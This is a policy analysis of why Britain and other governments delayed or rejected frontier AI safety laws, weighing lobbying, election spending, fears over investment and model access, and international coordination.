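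Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a written question to DSIT about whether ministers had received representations from AI companies on the bill's content or timing. Kanishka Narayan replied on 12 January 2026 that the government engaged with many groups, including AI companies, and pointed to the quarterly lists. He did not say whether companies had made representations about the bill, and the lists do not record what anyone said.

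Better documents are hard to get. The Good Lobby describes more than a year of freedom of information requests to seven European governments for records of their dealings with large technology companies over AI. The governments disclosed very little, and some refused outright. So the lack of a document showing that lobbying stopped the British bill is only weak evidence that lobbying didn't stop it.

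#### Pressure by other routes

Lobbying might have stopped the British bill indirectly. American companies could have persuaded the White House to oppose foreign AI laws, and British ministers could then have given way to the White House. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* links to a report that Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, meant to take the company's concerns about EU regulation directly to Trump. Kaplan had also discussed "the UK regulatory landscape" with Kyle on 5 February 2025. No public evidence shows that any company raised the British bill with the White House.

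Lobbying by creative businesses may have contributed to the second delay, in June 2025. On 10 March Kyle held a round table on AI and copyright with people from publishing, music and other creative businesses. By June he wanted the AI bill to cover copyright, which made it bigger and slower. The pressure continued under his successor, Liz Kendall, who met Universal Music Group about AI and copyright that October, according to DSIT (2026). These businesses wanted more regulation of AI companies, and may have delayed the testing duty without meaning to.

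### Influence that leaves no record of a meeting

Lobbying is only one way companies can affect a bill. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts on AI policy, mostly in the United States, and asked which forms of industry influence mattered most. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 interviews. It means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, for example by persuading them that any regulation would hand victory to China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in 10, and control over information in nine. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were important at that point.

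Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about the industry's influence. The study predates Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the heavy election spending by AI companies' backers. Its ranking still matters for the British case, because successful agenda-setting could stop a proposal before it reached a minister, and no list of meetings would show that this had happened.

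Officials also depend on AI companies for knowledge, because the developers know far more than any government about how they train their models and what goes wrong. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this imbalance, along with rapid change and concentrated resources, makes AI especially prone to capture. But it warns that lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public may expose it to capture. A minister could reasonably cite that warning as a reason to go slowly.

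Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in a US Senate judiciary subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Companies have also helped pay for technical staff in congressional offices. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that such staff made an office less likely to support the most extreme regulation. The reason could be industry influence, or that people who understand the technology are better able to recognize a badly drafted bill.

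In a 2026 letter, a UK parliamentary committee raised concern that Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's adviser on AI, had taken a global lobbying role. He took it well after the bill's first delays, so it cannot have caused them. An adviser who hopes for a job in the industry might favour it while in government, but nobody has produced evidence that this happened with the AI bill.

#### Counting capture in the news

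*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings and hiring former officials, and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common argument against regulation was that it stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 per cent of the articles.

These figures depend a lot on the researchers' choices. They picked 25 of the articles for being about regulation and capture, and lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of those, but in only 3 per cent of the other 75, which they sampled from Reuters. Two people labelled each article independently, and in 35 cases their labels had no mechanism in common before they discussed them. The list of mechanisms also includes governments "adopting industry framing", so a minister who sincerely believes that regulation harms growth could count as an example of capture.

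The paper mentions the delay to the British AI bill, but as an example of governments weakening rules themselves. Birhane and colleagues also say that their results do not show whether any of the mechanisms changed what governments did.

### The industry's money in American elections

American companies and investors can also try to influence who gets elected by funding super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

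The money came from two networks with different aims. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Other large donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife. The second network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and counts Anthropic as a major backer.

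Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By the middle of the year, 25 of the 28 candidates the network supported had won their primaries, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Those wins are weaker evidence that the spending worked if most of the candidates would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency groups inflate their record by giving small sums to favourites.

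The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Manhattan district. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Fortune (2026) put pro-safety groups' spending for him at $19 million. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and told both camps he would not take direction from them. A company that wanted a Congress hostile to AI regulation therefore gained little from Bores's defeat.

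After that the networks became cautious. By late October, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. That analysis, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), linked the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. The largest sum for a competitive race was the $4.8 million that two groups linked to Leading the Future spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

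This money cannot explain the missing laws in Britain, Australia or Canada. It also came too late to stop New York's legislature, which passed the RAISE Act two months before Leading the Future existed. It may mainly frighten legislators who have not yet sponsored a bill. One expert told Wei and colleagues that when Andreessen Horowitz, the two investors' firm, promised political donations in 2023, many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. A politician who watched the campaign against Bores might quietly decide to work on something else, although the November results make the threat of a similar campaign look weaker.

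### Developers that asked for rules

By autumn 2026, two leading developers were asking for legislation. In August, OpenAI wanted California to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, it backed a measure that would require independent audits of AI models (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

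OpenAI then asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", meaning tests that a model has to pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). At a session in Parliament in October, OpenAI and Anthropic also urged British parliamentarians to regulate AI (InternetUA, 2026, *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ*, relaying WIRED).

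This makes it harder to blame these two companies for the British refusal of December 2026, when Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory testing before release less than two months after they had asked for regulation. But it isn't evidence of their position in 2024 and 2025, when ministers first delayed the bill. OpenAI had publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) called the September appeal a U-turn. Google, Meta and Microsoft may also have wanted something different. Wei and colleagues noted that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

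Sceptics reply that companies back light rules to avoid strict ones, and some evidence supports this. One of Wei and colleagues' experts suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because complying would cost it little and competitors would have to match it. OpenAI's offer to the Australian inquiry also fits this view. It supported a duty to report incidents when the committee was considering much more. A national American law could also replace stricter state laws, as the network that Brockman helps to fund wants.

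But requiring a model to pass a test before release may not be a light rule, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does so. How strict the rule would be depends on who sets the pass mark and whether a regulator can enforce it, so OpenAI's support for the idea will be better evidence of its sincerity if it continues after a bill specifies those details.

The sceptics' argument also explains why governments pass weak laws better than why they fail to introduce any. If companies wanted a mild law as protection against a harsher one, the small testing bill that British ministers reportedly planned in 2024 should have suited them, since several already let AISI test their models. Perhaps they saw no need for protection in Britain, where there were no state laws to override and they would face no law at all if the mild one was dropped.

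### Where companies' objections changed a law

The best written evidence of influence comes from California. The legislature's analysis of SB 53 identifies the companies and trade groups that objected and what legislators conceded to them. Britain has no comparable document. The analysis also shows that companies weakened the bill, but it still became law.

SB 1047 is the strongest candidate for a bill that lobbying stopped. Companies publicly opposed it, Governor Newsom vetoed it, and a lighter bill became law a year later. However, Newsom's stated objections were to SB 1047's design, and some of the bill's critics were academics with no obvious financial interest. Lobbying probably contributed to the veto, but the public record doesn't show that he would have signed the bill without it.

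In Europe, companies had at least as much access as in Britain. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that senior members of the European Commission held 77 per cent of their registered meetings on AI in 2023 with the industry. Companies pressed for a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher compute threshold, so that the AI Act's rules would cover fewer developers. Cédric O, a former French minister and a co-founder of the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. The EU still passed the strictest frontier AI law in force. American companies that wanted to override state laws also lost badly when the Senate rejected the proposed moratorium in July 2025.

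Heavy lobbying therefore does not reliably stop frontier AI laws, but lobbying could still be decisive where a government is already unsure. Breese describes British ministers in October 2026 struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Even light lobbying might persuade a government in that state not to act.

The Productivity Commission's public advice can explain Australia's reversal in December 2025 without any private pressure. The commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails, and the government roughly followed that advice. Businesses could have influenced the commission, which takes submissions from anyone, but a submission shows only what its author wanted. No public document or witness connects a company's request to the cabinet's decision. The six duties the government promised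 in November 2026 also went well beyond the incident reporting that OpenAI had offered to support.

Canada's case is the easiest to explain without lobbying. AIDA died because Parliament's session ended, after a long committee dispute that was mostly about a privacy tribunal. Lobbying might have affected Evan Solomon's later decision not to revive the bill quickly. He argued that Canada would achieve little by acting alone. Companies often make that argument, but so do many people with nothing to gain from it.

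Nobody outside the Chinese government can really judge whether lobbying by AI companies stopped China's general AI law. The State Council gave no reason for dropping it from its plan, and China has no public lobbying register that could show who asked for what.

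## Did governments fear losing investment or access to models?

The British government feared losing investment or access to models, and by December 2026 a minister was saying so on television. Talk of competitiveness covers at least three fears: that AI companies might put their offices and data centres elsewhere, that the United States might retaliate in trade, and that developers might keep their newest models out of the country. Each needs separate evidence, because a company could easily keep investing in Britain while withholding a model there, or release the model there while investing elsewhere.

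### Reynolds's argument and Byrne's reply

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made the case about access on the BBC on 6 December 2026. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Britain depends on foreign models. The most advanced ones come first from the United States and then, after a time lag, from China, as Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, reports him saying.
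2. If Britain made independent testing before release a legal duty, it might lose access to those models.
3. Losing access would do more harm than the duty would prevent, which is why he called such a law "counter-productive".
4. So testing should not become a legal duty.

He added that no country could pass such a law alone, which is a separate argument about coordination.

The first step is mostly right. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he relied on frontier development being concentrated in two countries, and even the MPs who want a law accept that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

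Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Other product laws work this way. A foreign carmaker, for example, has to meet British safety standards to sell cars in Britain. This is a good answer to the claim that Britain cannot regulate a company based abroad, but it doesn't refute the second step, because a carmaker can also stop selling in Britain if the standards are too much trouble.

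Reynolds presented the second step only as a possibility, and his quoted remarks name no developer that had threatened to leave. There is some evidence against it. Burnham gathered from talks with AI companies that some people there wanted intervention, and according to Byrne's transcript, those companies included Anthropic. OpenAI had asked the US Congress for compulsory tests before release. Companies that want such rules are less likely to leave a country for adopting them, though these companies may have had American or international rules in mind.

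The third step depends on how much access Britain would lose. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. Permanently losing every leading model would put much of that at risk and leave British companies defending their computers with worse tools than their attackers have. Getting one company's model a few weeks late would cost far less. The committee also argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, so not having a law could also have an economic cost.

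### Washington and the first British delay

The reported reasons for the February 2025 delay were alignment with Washington and Britain's appeal to AI companies. These are closer to fears about trade and investment than to fears about losing access to models. Ministers may also have worried about access that winter, but the reports do not mention it.

The MP Chi Onwurah suspected that the government was also responding to American criticism. She told The Guardian that her committee had asked the science minister whether the bill was missing because JD Vance and Elon Musk had criticised European regulation, TechRepublic reported in March 2025. She did not report an answer. The technology department publicly acknowledged only the investment motive, promising proposals that would "incentivise innovation and investment".

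The United States did put pressure on foreign governments over technology regulation. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President Vance complained that they were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and warned that "America cannot and will not accept that". According to Law Gazette, the laws he named were the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and its data protection law.

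Britain's refusal to sign the summit's declaration is only modest evidence that ministers were following Washington. The government said it wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more attention to national security, which was nearly the opposite of Vance's objection.

Later that month Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose taxes or regulations singled out American technology companies. In June 2025 he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, a tax on the revenue of large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax within days. British ministers therefore had good reason to take the threats seriously.

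Britain also had a lot to lose. In May 2025 it agreed a deal that reduced American tariffs on British cars. In September, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain. In December the United States suspended the technology deal, reportedly out of frustration with Britain's digital services tax and food standards.

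Ministers had still not introduced an AI bill by then, so holding it back had not been enough to protect the deal. The delay may have prevented a worse dispute, but nobody can check that.

Fear of US retaliation probably explains part of the first delay, because the timing fits well. That fear would justify the delay only if a small bill about testing was likely to provoke retaliation, and if the harm from retaliation would have outweighed the bill's benefits. The first condition is doubtful. Trump's tariff threats were mainly about taxes and rules that cost American companies money or restricted their platforms, whereas several of the companies covered by the testing bill were already letting AISI examine their models.

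### Australia's Productivity Commission

Australia's best-documented economic worry was about losing the growth AI might bring, rather than losing investment or access to models. In an interim report in August 2025, the Productivity Commission estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. It recommended that the government pause the mandatory guardrails until gaps in existing law had been reviewed, and make AI-specific rules only as a last resort.

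The commission was mainly concerned that badly designed rules would slow Australian businesses' adoption of AI. Its estimate does not show how much of the A$116 billion the guardrails would have cost. The concern about adoption was reasonable for the guardrails, but it applies much less to the six duties promised in November 2026, which exclude businesses that only use AI. An Australian government could therefore accept the commission's reasoning and still regulate frontier developers.

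The advice is better evidence than there is for Britain, because the commission published it four months before the government dropped the guardrails. But it shows a fear of losing productivity at home, and doesn't show that ministers expected American companies to leave.

### Which models reached Europe late

Developers have withheld models from Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent (about 26) in the UK. The researchers found 68 instances in all and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation.

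The main cause was data protection law, particularly uncertainty about training models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or video faced more obstacles than text-only models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed or blocked any release.

Smith uses the 7 per cent figure to argue that Britain is already losing access to frontier models because of regulation. The figure is correct, but it includes many models that were never the best available. GovAI found that Britain had never had to wait for the model ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The EU had to wait once, in 2024, when Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus there 71 days late, though European software companies could build on the model from the first day.

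Most of the better-known delays involved consumer products and laws that had little to do with frontier safety. Google postponed its chatbot Bard in the EU in 2023 after the Irish data protection regulator raised concerns, according to the think tank CEPA. Bard reached British users in March and EU users in July. Meta announced in June 2024 that it could not yet bring upgrades of its Llama AI to Europe, and its assistant did not reach the EU until March 2025. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, for keeping its AI features off iPhones in the EU, where they arrived about five months after their American launch.

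A commentary in Fortune (2025) cited OpenAI's video generator Sora as another product delayed by European law. Sora reached Britain and the EU at the end of February 2025, less than three months after its launch elsewhere.

OpenAI reportedly blamed the AI Act when it held back a new ChatGPT voice feature in the EU in autumn 2024. Press reports pointed to the act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) found the connection unclear, because the ban covers only workplaces and schools. The ban was also not due to apply until February 2025. OpenAI announced the feature's release across the EU on 22 October, about a month after American users got it.

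GovAI relied on public sources to judge why companies delayed releases, and a company that is not ready to launch may prefer to blame a regulator. The figure of 56 could therefore be too high. But the data are weak evidence of how an enforceable frontier law would affect releases. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months when the data ended, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them.

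Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays, which GovAI attributes to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on what the law required. A British testing duty with a clear procedure and a deadline for the testers would therefore probably cause fewer delays than a vague one. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, wanted policymakers to treat late access as one factor in designing AI rules.

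### Access lost on American orders

The most dramatic loss of access so far came from US export controls, not European regulation. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards and could use their hacking abilities.

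Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone that Friday night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Two weeks later, the department let some trusted partners use Mythos again. It ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Britain lost access to models even though it had no frontier AI law. Byrne raised the delay with ministers on 8 July, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) reports that the Commons science committee concluded on 7 July that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology. GovAI suggested that American security concerns might now be a bigger barrier to European access than regulation.

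This probably helps explain why access featured so prominently in the British argument by December, as ministers had just seen how quickly the models could become unavailable. The June episode is a weak justification for refusing a law, though. It supports Reynolds's first step, that Britain is dependent, but the US government cut the supply for its own reasons. Avoiding regulation would protect Britain only if the next interruption came from a developer that disliked a British law, or from an American government looking for a reason to cut access.

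#### The EU's wait for Mythos

Reynolds has a better example in the EU's attempt to get access to Mythos. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave an early version to large American banks and the Pentagon but not to EU institutions, according to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*. Britain's AISI had been able to evaluate it. Someone comparing the two could conclude that a government with an AI law waits longer for access than one that relies on goodwill.

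But the law may also have helped the EU. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would use its enforcement powers from August to secure access to Mythos if necessary, IAPP reported. By 1 June, Anthropic had agreed to give access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Anthropic may have agreed partly because of the coming powers, or it may always have planned to widen access gradually.

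After the American order, the Commission confirmed on 1 July that ENISA still had no effective access, as MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports. The think tank CEPS (2026) complained that the EU had been waiting for access to a model that threatened its own infrastructure, and that Washington could block that access overnight. It wanted the EU to build up its own ability to evaluate models so that its existing rules would have some effect.

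### The cost of complying

A developer is more likely to withhold a model if complying with the rules is expensive. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. The total is roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value, which could matter to a small software company. But these figures concern products such as hiring software, and they predate the act's rules for general-purpose models.

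For frontier developers, the main costs of complying are fixed, so they take up a smaller share of revenue as the company grows. Suppose a developer needs 50 people, at $500,000 each a year, to write safety plans, work with evaluators and report incidents. The total of $25 million would be 5 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million a year, the point at which most of California's duties start, but only 0.25 per cent for a company with $10 billion. The staffing figure is a guess, but even if the developer needed 200 people, the larger company would be spending 1 per cent of its revenue.

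Leading developers also do much of this work already. They test their models for dangerous capabilities, and those that sell in the EU must assess risks and report serious incidents there. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, recommends that Britain align its rules with the EU's requirements and companies' existing commitments. A developer would then have little to gain by avoiding Britain. The study accepts that strict British rules could deny people the benefits of AI without reducing global risks much, and that Britain has less influence over developers than the EU, which is a larger market.

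Delay could cost a developer more than staff would. If a compulsory test held up a model for a month while competitors released theirs, the developer might well launch in other countries first. Ministers could limit that risk by allowing the release if AISI missed its deadline, but the public would then be less protected whenever AISI was overstretched.

### Light regulation and investment

Britain's experience gives little support to the idea that light regulation brings investment by itself. It has never had a frontier AI law, yet Kanishka Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee in July 2026 that the country "barely features" in global data-centre capacity, while the United States has about 75 per cent. Narayan claimed more than £28 billion of private investment for the government's AI growth zones, areas set aside for data centres, but he credited this to faster permits and planning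 and did not mention the lack of a frontier AI law.

American companies also announced their £31 billion of investment in September 2025, when the British government was still officially planning an AI bill. The prospect of a bill did not deter them, although they may not have believed it was coming.

The fear of losing investment is more reasonable for rules about where companies build and train, such as Australia's conditions on local training, than for rules about what they sell. The promised British law would have applied to developers because of the models they make, so a company could not have escaped it by moving a data centre from Wales to Norway if it went on selling the same model in Britain.

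California is harder to compare, since its developers were there long before SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco since the law took effect in January 2026, but the law imposes light requirements and moving would be expensive.

In November 2026 Australia's government claimed that safety rules attract investment rather than deter it. The claim has some merit, because a company planning a data centre that will run for decades may prefer known duties to the risk of stricter ones after the next incident, and customers may buy more AI if they trust it. But Australia had not published the text of its law, so investors could not yet have responded to its details. The country also offers land, energy and a stable legal system, and it would be easy to credit the rules with investment that these had attracted.

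## Are governments waiting for one another?

British ministers now say, in effect, that governments are waiting for one another. Andy Burnham wants common international principles before a national law, and Jonathan Reynolds has argued that no single country could pass one. Canada's AI minister gave a similar reason in 2025 for not hurrying to revive AIDA.

The dates fit this explanation badly. When British ministers first delayed their bill, in the winter of 2024–25, no Western government was yet enforcing duties on frontier developers. By the time Reynolds rejected compulsory testing in December 2026, the EU and California could both fine developers and South Korea's law was in force. A government that was only waiting for others to act should have become more willing to legislate over those two years. Perhaps ministers were waiting for the United States in particular, where Congress never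 acted.

### Two reasons to hold back

A government may be willing to legislate if enough others do, but afraid of doing it alone, which game theorists call an assurance game. Or it may face a prisoner's dilemma, in which it prefers not to legislate whatever the others do, because it can benefit from the safer models their laws produce without the burden of a law of its own.

The scores below are invented. Each cell gives government A's score and then government B's, and higher is better.

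**Assurance game**

| | B legislates | B stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A legislates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A stays out | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B legislates | B stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A legislates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A stays out | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The two games differ only in what a government gets by staying out while the other legislates, which is 3 in the assurance game and 5 in the prisoner's dilemma.

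In the assurance game, A should do whatever it expects B to do. If A thinks B will legislate with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from legislating and 3p + 2(1 − p) from staying out, so it should legislate if p is above two-thirds. A published bill or an agreed start date in B's country could be enough to persuade A to legislate.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by staying out even if it is certain that B will legislate. Both governments therefore stay out and score 2 each, when they could have scored 4. Promises don't help, so someone has to penalize staying out, for example through tariffs or loss of market access. A penalty of more than 2 points makes legislating the better choice whatever B does. A penalty between 1 and 2 points turns the dilemma into an assurance game, where trust matters again.

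For the kind of law Britain promised, the assurance game seems to fit better. A country that imports most of its models gains little by refusing to require tests and incident reports that developers already have to provide elsewhere. It can still benefit without passing its own law, since a developer that fixes a model to comply with EU rules will often sell the same model in Britain. Switzerland may be taking this approach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert's view that the country has so little AI law of its own because it relies on the reach of the EU's AI Act. But a country that relies on another jurisdiction's law has no right to the incident reports and no power to give developers orders.

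The prisoner's dilemma fits the United States and China better, at least for rules that would slow development, because each would gain if only the other slowed down. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* argues that weak international guardrails benefit both countries by helping them keep their dominance of the market.

Some governments may not be in either game, because they expect to gain from a law whatever others do. The EU legislated first. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, none of which has a frontier developer, have drafted bills that would require model providers to carry out evaluations, assess risks and report incidents. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the four bills had been enacted by the end of July 2026, so these countries are better evidence that governments will draft a law without waiting for others than that they will pass one.

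### When a developer would leave a market

In the assurance game, governments mainly fear that developers will abandon a country that acts alone. A developer's decision depends on how the cost of complying compares with its profit from that market. As an invented example, suppose that complying with a new law costs a developer £50 million a year, and that the developer makes a profit of £30 million a year in each of several similar countries before paying that cost.

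| Who legislates | Profit at stake | Added cost | What the developer does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One country | £30 million | £50 million | Leaves |
| Two countries with the same rules | £60 million | £50 million | Complies |
| Five countries with the same rules | £150 million | £50 million | Complies |
| Five countries with five different sets of rules | £150 million | £250 million | Leaves all five |
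| One country, when EU law already forces £45 million of the spending | £30 million | £5 million | Complies |

Two countries are enough here, and the other three provide a margin in case costs are higher or profits lower than expected. Sharing one set of rules matters more than adding countries, because the developer then pays to comply only once. If the EU has already forced the developer to do most of that spending, a country can act alone without driving it out.

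The last row is realistic for only some duties. Developers that sell in the EU must already assess risks and report serious incidents, so a British law requiring copies of the same documents would add little. Compulsory testing by AISI before release would add more, because the EU does not require officials to examine models at that stage.

The example also leaves out several things that could change the developer's decision, including precedent. In the last row, the developer still makes £25 million a year after complying. It might leave anyway if it thought leaving would deter ten other countries from each adding £5 million of duties. This would be risky, because those countries might still add the duties and a competitor could take its customers.

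Liability could matter more than the cost of staff. A test report that describes a dangerous capability might later help someone sue the developer, perhaps in an American court. If the British law added a 3 per cent chance each year of losing a £1 billion case, the expected cost would rise by £30 million a year, which together with the £5 million for compliance would be more than the market was worth. A law could reduce this risk by keeping some test results confidential, but the public would then learn less.

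Developers also have options in between complying and leaving the market. They can withhold one model or release it a few weeks late, as they have sometimes done in Europe.

### Whether EU rules spread

Whether other countries need to coordinate at all depends partly on how far the EU's rules already reach. EU rules can spread in two ways, both of which scholars call the "Brussels effect". Companies may apply them worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than two, or other governments may copy them into their own laws.

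Few governments have copied the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* contrasts it with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which many countries imitated. The paper found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, though it also pointed to two AI laws in Peru that echo the EU's approach. Canada's bill has since lapsed, and Brazil's was still in committee in July 2026. South Korea passed a general AI law with duties for large models, but its compute threshold is ten times the EU's.

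Governments have borrowed the EU's choice of topics far more than its use of binding law. Schwab and colleagues examined individual provisions in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Most had adopted provisions on at least three of four subjects: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to carry out evaluations.

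It is less clear how far companies carry EU practices abroad. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing arguments. Christoph (2026) argues that companies can vary their compliance by market more easily under the AI Act than they could under the GDPR. Companies had to rebuild their data systems for the GDPR, and had little reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else. With AI, a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give the full safety documents only to Europeans. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety measures in the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much.

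Both could be right about different duties. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, users in every country get the same refusals unless the developer makes the extra effort to remove them elsewhere. An incident report goes only to the authority that can demand it. Britain can therefore get some of the benefit of EU law without passing its own, but not the information in incident reports, which is also what a British law could most easily obtain.

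EU rules can also affect foreign suppliers through contracts. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which draws on evidence from four African countries, explains that an EU client may require a foreign supplier to provide information or monitor its systems even where the act does not apply to the supplier directly. These requirements mostly concern businesses further down the supply chain, and they give the supplier's own government no new power.

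*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) concludes that the EU AI Act's influence abroad is better understood as "experimentalist governance", in which the EU's approach is one among several and governments learn from one another. New York is a good example of this learning, though it learned from California rather than the EU. Governor Hochul took most of New York's final text from California's SB 53 without waiting for a national agreement.

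### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's plan is more ambitious than copying other governments. On 30 November 2026 he proposed the Manchester Compact, a set of guardrails covering human control, openness, independent checks and misuse. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree to it in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

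Some governments want an international agreement. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a "global compact on AI" at the G20's Johannesburg summit in 2025, despite American opposition, as Bhaumik reported in *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand*. In September 2026 Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany and Canada, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham: Storbritannia vil lede utvikling av globale KI-standarder* (2026). The next day, Burnham offered Britain as a neutral mediator in a speech to the United Nations.

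The G20 is a difficult place to do this. Before a ministerial meeting that September, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). On 2 September every member endorsed the American text, the Carolina Principles, which favours rules for each sector and advises against new AI regulators (The Star, 2026, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*). Britain endorsed it less than three months before Burnham announced the compact.

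The two texts could coexist in principle, since the experts who check developers need not work for a new regulator. President Trump is a bigger obstacle. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes his September post, in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He sounded more open to guardrails in November, but still opposed robust regulation.

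The Carolina Principles also suggest that a G20 agreement may do little to constrain governments. They are not binding, and Australia, a G20 member, promised a new AI regulator ten weeks after endorsing them, despite their advice against regulators. Another government could just as easily sign the Manchester Compact and never pass a law. Burnham has announced no penalty for failing to legislate and no deadline for doing so. As it stands, the compact would not solve a prisoner's dilemma, and it would give governments only weak assurance that others will legislate.

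Burnham hopes to repeat the success of Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises a Politico analysis. But the crash had already hurt most of the countries Brown was negotiating with. Chatham House researchers cited by Schwab and colleagues expect meaningful global coordination on AI to become feasible only after a comparable cross-border crisis.

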